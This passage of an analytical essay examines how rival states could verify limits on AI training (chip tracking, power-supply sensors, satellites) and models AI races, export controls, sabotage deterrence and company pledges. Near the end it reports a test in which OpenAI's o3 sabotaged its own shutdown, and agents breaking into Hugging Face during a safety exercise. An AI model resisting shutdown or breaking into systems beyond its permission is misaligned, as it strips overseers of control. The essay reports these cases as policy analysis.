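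Inspectors would then compare the number of declared chips with the number manufacturers had sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Sales records can also be false. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misrepresenting where servers with restricted Nvidia chips were going, as Dodge and Hochberg report. Tracking new chips is easier than finding old ones, so the unaccounted-for chips would matter less as old chips wore out.

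Inspectors would next visit the declared sites to count chips and install cameras. This is more intrusive than counting missiles, because AI chips have both civilian and military uses. A data centre may hold bank records, hospital systems, a company's unreleased models and military projects. Inspectors who examined every program to find a forbidden one would see much of this. Sensors and limits on connections are attractive because they can separate training from other work without revealing the contents of either.

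Even honest operators would then have to show what their chips had been used for. The table is based on an assumed rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, roughly what an H100 might achieve in a large training run. It shows how long a hidden site would need to exceed each cap, and how much of a million known chips' yearly activity inspectors would have to account for to rule out a violation.

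| Cap on one training run | Hidden site with 10,000 chips | Hidden site with 100,000 chips | Known activity to account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 3 days | 7 hours | 99.99% |
| 10²⁵ operations | 29 days | 3 days | 99.92% |
| 10²⁷ operations | 8 years | 9.5 months | 92% |

The loosest cap leaves room for mistakes. But a million chips could exceed the strictest cap in about 40 minutes, so a developer could hide a violation in an hour of unexplained activity.

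Sensors might provide much of the necessary evidence. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded its current for more than 23 hours. He fitted a detector to recordings of idle time and ordinary inference to flag anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained training, even when he disguised the training in five ways. In a test of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

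Kimpson also describes two studies from 2026, by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Rahman and Tajdari, that trained programs on examples of both permitted and forbidden work. The programs were right 97 and 98 per cent of the time, but detection fell as low as 48 per cent in one study and 43 per cent in the other against some disguises they had not seen before. A further test in Gargiulo and Kulp's study brought detection back up to at least 98 per cent. With Kimpson's approach, inspectors don't have to predict every disguise.

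Kimpson's results come from a single chip running a small model, and the disguises did not adapt to the detector. At the false-alarm rate he found, a data centre of 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could look for thousands of chips raising alarms together, as would happen in a large training run, but they would first have to show that this works. They would also need an uncorrupted recording of the permitted work. Kimpson found that an operator who corrupted the recording could make the detector miss hidden training without raising any alarm. Inspectors could test the detector by running some training themselves, but that would not expose every kind of corruption.

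Inspections and sensors cover only the sites that inspectors know about, so outside intelligence would have to find the others. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which automated analysis of satellite images identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. They conclude that satellites can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100 chips if nobody hides them. They cannot rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. A site with 100 chips could fit in a shipping container.

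Outside monitoring is therefore best suited to a high cap, which a hidden site of 10,000 chips would need years to exceed. The same site could exceed either of the two lower caps within a month. The 2025 draft agreement that Scher co-wrote, which proposes the strictest cap, would also require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100s. Satellites could not find groups as small as that, so governments would have to trace almost every chip.

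### Better algorithms and the time left to respond

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so a fixed cap on operations becomes less restrictive each year. Suppose the number needed for a given ability falls by two thirds annually. A model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take about 10²⁶ in two years, and a developer could then train it openly, well below a cap of 10²⁷. Negotiators could lower the cap, but a lower cap is harder to verify because a hidden site with 10,000 chips could by then train the model in about eleven months instead of eight years.

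Governments could try to slow AI research itself by restricting it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, including whistleblowers, automated reviews of code and sting operations. The paper leaves open which research a treaty should forbid. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to advanced AI, chip design or chip manufacture, few enough for governments to notice if many of them disappeared from public work. But monitoring them would intrude on their lives, and a few people may be enough to develop a useful idea. Limits on chips would also slow research, because scientists need computing power to test their ideas.

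Adding chips would make cheating faster even if algorithms stopped improving. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and one that starts six months behind. Both stop improving their models but continue to add chips. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. After two years, it would need only 5.7 months. Under the costs and benefits that Gan assumes, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens about 19 months into the pause. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months, but if it cost twice as much, the two countries could not sustain an agreement.

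The AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios about advanced AI, proposes a pause from 2035 to 2040 in its Plan A. Five years is much longer than any of Gan's results allow. But his figures are illustrations, not estimates of what the United States or China would gain or lose. They also leave out the damage that inspections might do to security, which would make an agreement harder to reach.

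In Gan's model, the follower catches up sooner because its stock of chips grows. Freezing both countries' chip stocks as well would remove that cause. Inspectors can track new chips better than the rest of the supply, so a pause in training and a limit on chip production would support each other. Better algorithms could still shorten the time to respond.

Coe and Vaynman's model also suggests that faster progress would require better monitoring. In the earlier example, one state had to detect 54 per cent of its rival's failed attempts to arm if each attempt had a 10 per cent chance of success. The requirement falls to 15 per cent if the chance is 5 per cent, and rises to 99 per cent if it is 15 per cent. If better chips and algorithms make a secret project more likely to succeed between inspections, monitoring that was once good enough may no longer deter it.

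### Enforcement inside China

Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. *A Narrow Path*, a treaty proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would give national regulators enough independence to close AI projects and prosecute offenders. That independence would fit badly with China's political system, in which regulators answer to the Communist Party and to ministries that may want a company to succeed, so an agency might under-report a training run or accept a test that a developer had manipulated.

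Local officials might obstruct enforcement even if Beijing supported it, because they gain from economic growth and successful local companies. During a national campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect local industry. A province with a leading AI company might likewise delay inspectors or control what they saw. Companies might also divide a large project into parts that each appeared to be below the cap.

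Dodge and Hochberg expect the Party to make sure that Chinese companies ignore a treaty. The pollution case suggests that violations could happen even if Beijing wanted to prevent them. That uncertainty makes it harder for Washington to choose a response. Sanctions on the central government might push it to control its provinces, but they would also punish leaders who had tried to comply. And if Washington always excused local violations, Beijing could order a violation and blame local officials.

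China could enforce a treaty reasonably well without independent regulators. Cheating on pollution declined after Beijing sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed local officials. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects China's civil nuclear industry alongside Chinese agencies that belong to Party-led ministries. The Party also has committees inside technology companies and could tell those committees to enforce a limit on AI. Beijing might even welcome foreign inspectors, because they could tell it what provincial officials were hiding.

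These arrangements would do little if Beijing itself decided to cheat. Once Chinese factories could supply enough advanced chips, foreign export controls would hurt China less, so it would have less to lose by cheating. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably "many years behind", according to The Straits Times. A treaty could prepare for that change by giving China benefits it would still value then, such as access to foreign markets. American companies also have commercial reasons to evade a cap, so Chinese inspectors would need the same access in the United States.

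### Which limits rivals could verify

The United States and China could already verify a limit on very large data centres fairly well without entering each other's buildings. They could watch construction by satellite and compare it with what they know about chip sales and electricity use. A limit on the total number of chips would be much harder to verify, because too many existing chips have no known location.

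If rivals admitted inspectors, the inspectors could count the chips at declared sites and check that they stayed there. Cameras and limits on connections could also give the rivals some confidence that nobody was using those sites for a very large training run. They could then partly verify a high cap on training, although one of them could still break it at a large hidden site. To check more precisely what chips were doing, or to test each other's models confidentially, they would need better hardware and sensors that had survived serious attempts to deceive them.

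No current method could prove that a rival had no secret model, had stopped all research into better algorithms, or would keep humans in command of its weapons during a war. Compliance with a low cap on training also cannot be proven as long as the locations of so many chips are unknown. Countries may still want agreements on these points, but they would have to rely on each side's own reasons to comply.

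Dodge and Hochberg are mostly right that inspectors cannot check models and talent. But a large data centre's electricity use is hard to hide, and inspectors could check much of its computing time if its owner let them in.

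## What abandoning agreement on AI would lead to

If rivals agreed to limit AI today, they could not detect every violation. An imperfect agreement may still be better than none, depending on what the rivals would do without it. They could deny each other chips, try to stay ahead by moving faster, or threaten to wreck any project that came too close to success. Unlike in most arms races, the winner of an AI race may also be unable to control what it has built.

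### When both sides share the danger

Suppose two countries can each race to build a very powerful AI system or hold back. In this example, with invented numbers, winning the race is worth 10 points, losing it is worth 0, and each country gets 6 if both hold back. If either country races, there is a chance *d* of a disaster that leaves both with −30. A country that races alone expects 10(1 − *d*) − 30*d*, or 10 − 40*d*. If both race, each has an even chance of winning and expects 5 − 35*d*.

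| Chance of disaster | Both restrain | Racing alone | Both race | Restraining alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6 | 9.2 | 4.3 | −0.6 |
| 10% | 6 | 6 | 1.5 | −3 |
| 20% | 6 | 2 | −2 | −6 |

Below 10 per cent, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 10 per cent, it becomes a stag hunt, because racing against a restrained rival is then worth less than 6. At 20 per cent, restraint is the better choice if the rival is at least 50 per cent likely to restrain itself, and at 40 per cent the rival need only be 20 per cent likely to do so.

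The two countries may disagree about *d*. Suppose A puts it at 20 per cent and B at 2 per cent, and each knows what the other believes. B races because it expects 9.2 points from racing alone and only 6 from mutual restraint. A knows this and races too, since by its own estimate it would get −2 from racing and −6 from holding back. Neither has lied or misread the other, so reassurance would not help. A could try to persuade B that the danger is greater. It could also seek an agreement that penalises racing by more than 3.2 points, which would make B hold back even if it never changed its mind.

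### Whether fear of disaster would stop a race

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar choice between a leading and a trailing country. It sets the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 per cent and varies how bad the catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning. If the catastrophe is bad enough, each country pauses whatever the other does. If it is mild, both race, especially when they are nearly level. In between, both may prefer a joint pause but fear being the only one to stop, or the leader may pause while the follower races to overtake it.

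Changing the 15 per cent in the example above to 5 per cent turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel and colleagues infer the 15 per cent from surveys of AI researchers, and note that median forecasts of outright human extinction are often around 5 per cent. They also argue that fear of uncontrolled AI is growing, but they rely mostly on open letters and opinion polls, which are weak evidence of what the leaders of the United States and China believe. Two members of Roussel's team work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

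*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which a country's security depends on its own AI capability minus some fraction of its rival's. It argues that the risk of domination is immediate, while disaster lies in the future. This may describe how some officials think, but the prisoner's dilemma follows from leaving the disaster out of the payoffs.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, accounts for the disaster and still concludes that it would not deter anyone. In the example, a country facing a rival that is certain to race expects 5(1 − *d*) − 30*d* from racing and −30*d* from restraint. The 30*d* cancels out, so racing is better by 5(1 − *d*) however bad the disaster would be. Both countries therefore race even when *d* is above 14 per cent, where they expect to end up worse off than if they had lost without a disaster.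 Tan calls this range the "suicide region". It grows as the disaster gets worse, and doubling the harm to 60 would lower the threshold to about 8 per cent.

Tan contrasts this result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which a large enough risk makes mutual restraint stable. The two results are compatible because Abraham, Kavner and Moon ask what countries would choose before a race begins, while Tan assumes the rival is already racing. So fear of disaster can sustain an agreement, but it may not end a race once each side concludes that the other will not stop.

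Tan's result also depends on one racer being about as dangerous as two. If a second racer raised the chance of disaster from 20 per cent to more than about 31 per cent, a country in the example would do better to stop racing even if its rival continued. Two hurried projects might well be more dangerous than one, but nobody has measured by how much.

Tan proposes sharing the prize as one remedy. In the example, if the winner had to give half of its 10 points to the loser, a country would gain nothing by joining a race that its rival had begun. But a winner with a decisive advantage could break its promise to share, so this remedy is also an agreement that someone would have to enforce.

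*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which two AI companies can change speed at any time, rather than choosing once between stopping and going. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and danger arises only when the more advanced company gets ahead of that research. A disaster would end both companies' profits.

To illustrate their result with numbers, suppose that a company's progress at full speed raises its profits at a rate of 40 per cent a year and its rival's progress lowers them by 20 per cent. Safety research moves at half of full speed, and whenever a company is ahead of safety research, there is a constant annual risk of disaster. If that risk is below 10 per cent, the companies race. Between 10 and 20 per cent, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both stable, and which one the companies do depends on what they expect of each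 other. Above 20 per cent, an endless race is no longer stable, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. If safety research moved at three quarters of full speed, the two thresholds would fall to 5 and 10 per cent.

Funding safety research could therefore substitute for some diplomacy. However, the model assumes that both companies know how far safety research has progressed and how dangerous it is to be ahead of it. People in the industry disagree most about these two points.

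### How much rivals should know about each other

Better information about a rival can make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams, each with an ability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest ability minus safety builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

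A team gets 1 point if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* measures enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams.

| Maximum ability | Enmity | No team knows any ability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
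| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The percentages are chances of disaster. When abilities are public, the leader cuts its precautions just enough to stay ahead of the team behind it, so its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. Teams that know nothing can't tell whether they are in a close race, so they have less reason to cut corners. But the bottom row shows that with less enmity, it can be safer for everyone to know every team's abilities than for each team to know only its own.

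Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion about secrecy. In an extension of their model, a company's progress stays hidden until it releases a product, so a company that breaks an understanding to go slowly can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. With the numbers used above, an annual risk of 15 per cent, and future profits discounted at 30 per cent a year, the understanding holds only if progress stays hidden for no more than about three years. If the risk is 12 per cent, the limit is about 13 months. If the risk is high enough, the companies can keep to a safe pace however long progress stays hidden.

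The models differ because in Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their precautions once and cannot make their restraint depend on what rivals do. A team that learns a rival is close can only respond by taking more risks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond when a rival speeds up, so the prospect of being found out discourages them from speeding up. Spying on a rival's laboratories may therefore make an uncontrolled race worse, but it could help hold an agreement together.

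Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a hidden model poses no danger until it is released. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise, which suggests that this assumption is too optimistic. That is another reason to want to know what companies have built but not released.

### What chip controls have achieved

Chinese companies have found two main ways around American controls on advanced chips, the first of which is smuggling. Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026) describes an American indictment alleging that smugglers used hairdryers to move serial-number labels from genuine Nvidia servers to dummy machines, then sent the real servers to China. The second was to rent chips abroad, since the controls covered shipments but not use. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports that Megaspeed,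 a Singapore-based company with data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years. American officials suspect diversion, which Megaspeed denies.

The United States has closed these gaps in stages. In May 2026 the Commerce Department stated that exporters need a licence to supply any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever that company is based (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). The rule of 16 November extended control to rented computing. Its threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a calculation quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above that level have 90 days to obtain a licence, so nobody can yet measure the rule's effect.

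Even perfect enforcement would allow some training below the threshold. At the effective speed assumed earlier for an H100, 750 chips would take about 39 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the strictest proposed cap on a training run. They would take just over a year to reach 10²⁵ operations and more than a century to reach 10²⁷. The rule would therefore mainly restrict the largest models and do little about smaller ones.

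It is hard to say how much the earlier controls slowed China. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, cited a White House statement that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand. He told Hindustan Times, in *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, that the new rule was overdue but that everything would depend on enforcement. If the White House is right, the controls made one of China's leading developers go abroad to use advanced chips but did not stop it from using them.

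Kulacki goes further and thinks it fair to conclude that decades of American restrictions have failed to slow Chinese technology. He cites analysts who believe the restrictions sped it up by forcing China to rely on itself. But he concedes that nobody can know how China would have developed without them, which weakens his conclusion. The behaviour of Chinese companies also counts against it. According to The Tech Portal, they were trying to reserve computing capacity abroad before the November rule, which they would have had little reason to do if Chinese chips were just as good. The controls probably create real difficulties for China and may delay it, though by how long is unknown.

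American policy has also moved in both directions. A rule in the Federal Register sets conditions for selling some advanced chips to China, including an independent laboratory check of every shipment and a list of the buyer's remote users in China and several other countries. In November, Trump suggested that the United States might sell China Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they would no longer be the best, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Selling older chips keeps China some distance behind but does not stop it from advancing.

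Controls don't require a treaty with China, but they need other governments to cooperate. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that the Commerce Department will consider how well each country enforces its own controls when reviewing licences, and that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. These disclosures could also help police an agreement.

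The rule also sets a boundary that Beijing can see. It exempts small amounts of computing and qualifying systems that recommend products or videos. If Washington explained that it meant to restrict only the training of the most advanced models, and kept to that, the threshold could work as a tacit limit. If it kept lowering the threshold without explanation, China would have more reason to believe that the aim was to hold back its whole economy.

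### What a faster race would bring

A country with a long lead and little fear of disaster may be right to prefer a race. Suppose the leader in the first example has a 90 per cent chance of winning if both countries race. It then expects 9(1 − *d*) − 30*d* points from racing, which is more than the 6 points from mutual restraint if *d* is below about 7.7 per cent, and less if *d* is higher. To persuade a leader that expects more from racing, an agreement would have to offer it better terms than an equal split.

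Speed can also make a leader safer, if it uses its lead to take precautions. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a longer lead makes the winner safer. But a leader that uses its whole lead to go even faster has no extra time for precautions.

Dodge and Hochberg recommend developing AI as quickly as possible, but they also supply some evidence against doing so. They report that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, a programming tool made by the American company Anthropic, to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, and penetrated about four of them. China did not need to match American models to use one against American interests. A faster American programme would give such groups better tools unless companies could also block their access.

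Dodge and Hochberg also cite a May 2025 test in which researchers tried to shut down several AI models. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when it had been told to allow the shutdown. Dodge and Hochberg take such results as a sign that AI is beginning to act to protect itself. If they are right, disaster is more likely than in an ordinary arms race, and hurrying is more dangerous. The test was contrived, and it is weak evidence of how a model would behave in normal use. But anyone who treats such results as a reason to fear AI should also consider them when deciding how fast to build it.

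Two governments racing to develop AI would still need to talk. They would need a hotline, and each would want to know whether the other was about to let a poorly understood system control weapons or power grids. Even a country determined to win would have an interest in stopping the losing side from taking desperate risks near the end of the race.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state tried to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks on a training run and go as far as bombing data centres. Each state would expect this and so would not try. Fudenberg and Koh note that the AI Futures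 Project's Plan A also relies partly on threats against data centres.

Sabotage that only stops a race may not deter a country from starting one. In the first example, suppose that a successful attack returns both countries to the 6 points they would have had from restraint. A country that puts *d* at 2 per cent then gets 9.2 if it escapes attack and 6 if its project is wrecked, so it loses nothing by racing. Iklé made the same objection to responses that only restore the earlier position. If the attack also destroyed equipment worth 5 points, the country would be deterred once it thought its rival had more than a 39 per cent chance of finding and wrecking the project.

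The rival must also be willing to attack. Suppose that sabotage is certain to work but might start a war that leaves both countries with −30. A rival that puts the chance of an AI disaster at 20 per cent would expect −6 if it did nothing, so it should attack if the chance of war is below one third. If it puts the chance of disaster at 2 per cent, that limit falls to about 18 per cent. The threat is therefore most credible from a government that is very frightened of AI, which is also the government most likely to attack on weak evidence.

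Critics doubt that a state would know when to act, because a data centre close to a breakthrough looks like any other. The attack might come too late, or hit a project that posed no threat. Wrecking a data centre also does not destroy copies of a model kept elsewhere. A state that feared sabotage might hide or bury its chips, which would make attack and inspection harder. Supporters can answer that the largest projects still need conspicuous sites, and that governments that feel threatened may resort to sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it.

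If rivals relied on threats to restrain each other's AI projects, both would be safer knowing in advance what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggested clear rules of escalation, data centres far from cities, and ways to distinguish threatening projects from acceptable ones. A threat also works only if the other side believes that restraint will spare it. The parties would therefore need a shared understanding of what was off limits, some evidence that each was complying, and a quick way to explain accidents. Otherwise, an AI agent that broke into a foreign data centre by mistake could look like the start of a sabotage campaign.

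### Conditional promises among AI companies

AI companies face the same choice on a smaller scale. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it gave up that promise and would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In the first example, a company that pauses while its rival races does worse than one that races too, so the change is what we would expect from Tan's argument.

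However, the new condition is the size of the company's lead, not reciprocity from its rivals. A company that promises to hold back only when it is well ahead gives its rivals no reason to do the same, and they can end the pause by catching up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's precautions also depend on the size of its lead.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for companies to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh write that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support. Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company and can see models before release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. The other steps Amodei proposed,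 industry coordination on the pace of progress and cooperation between countries, depend on other parties.

The pledge to match is closer to reciprocity, since each company accepts a burden that its rival has also accepted. But the companies agree only to be watched, without agreeing to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh think that embedded evaluators could help companies keep to a safe pace by shortening the time that progress stays hidden. Even so, racing remains a stable outcome in their model however short that time is. Armstrong and colleagues' result also suggests that, without an agreement to slow down, companies might take more risks if they learned that they were nearly level.

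The effect of evaluations also depends on whom the evaluators can tell. If they report only to the company that admits them, its rivals learn nothing and have no more reason to hold back than before, but reports that reveal too much give away trade secrets. An evaluator might instead confirm only that a company had stayed within an agreed pace. The companies would first have to agree on that pace, and an agreement between competitors to slow down could conflict with competition law. Some critics already suspect that government limits would mainly protect the largest companies.

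The announcements do not show that either company has carried out its pledge. To show that, each would have to name its evaluators, say which unreleased models they can examine, and let them publish findings that the company dislikes. There is some precedent for such outside scrutiny. In May 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside companies. But a single assessment gives rivals much less assurance than continuous access, because a company could speed up after the assessors left.

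Even if Anthropic and OpenAI keep their promises, other companies may not join them. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, with a maximum ability of 2, an enmity of 1 and every ability public, the chance of disaster rises from 42 per cent with two teams to 67 per cent with five. Chinese developers have made no matching pledge to admit American evaluators, and Anthropic could hardly verify one by itself. American companies that expected Chinese developers to race would again be tempted to race too, unless the two governments agreed on limits for both countries' developers.
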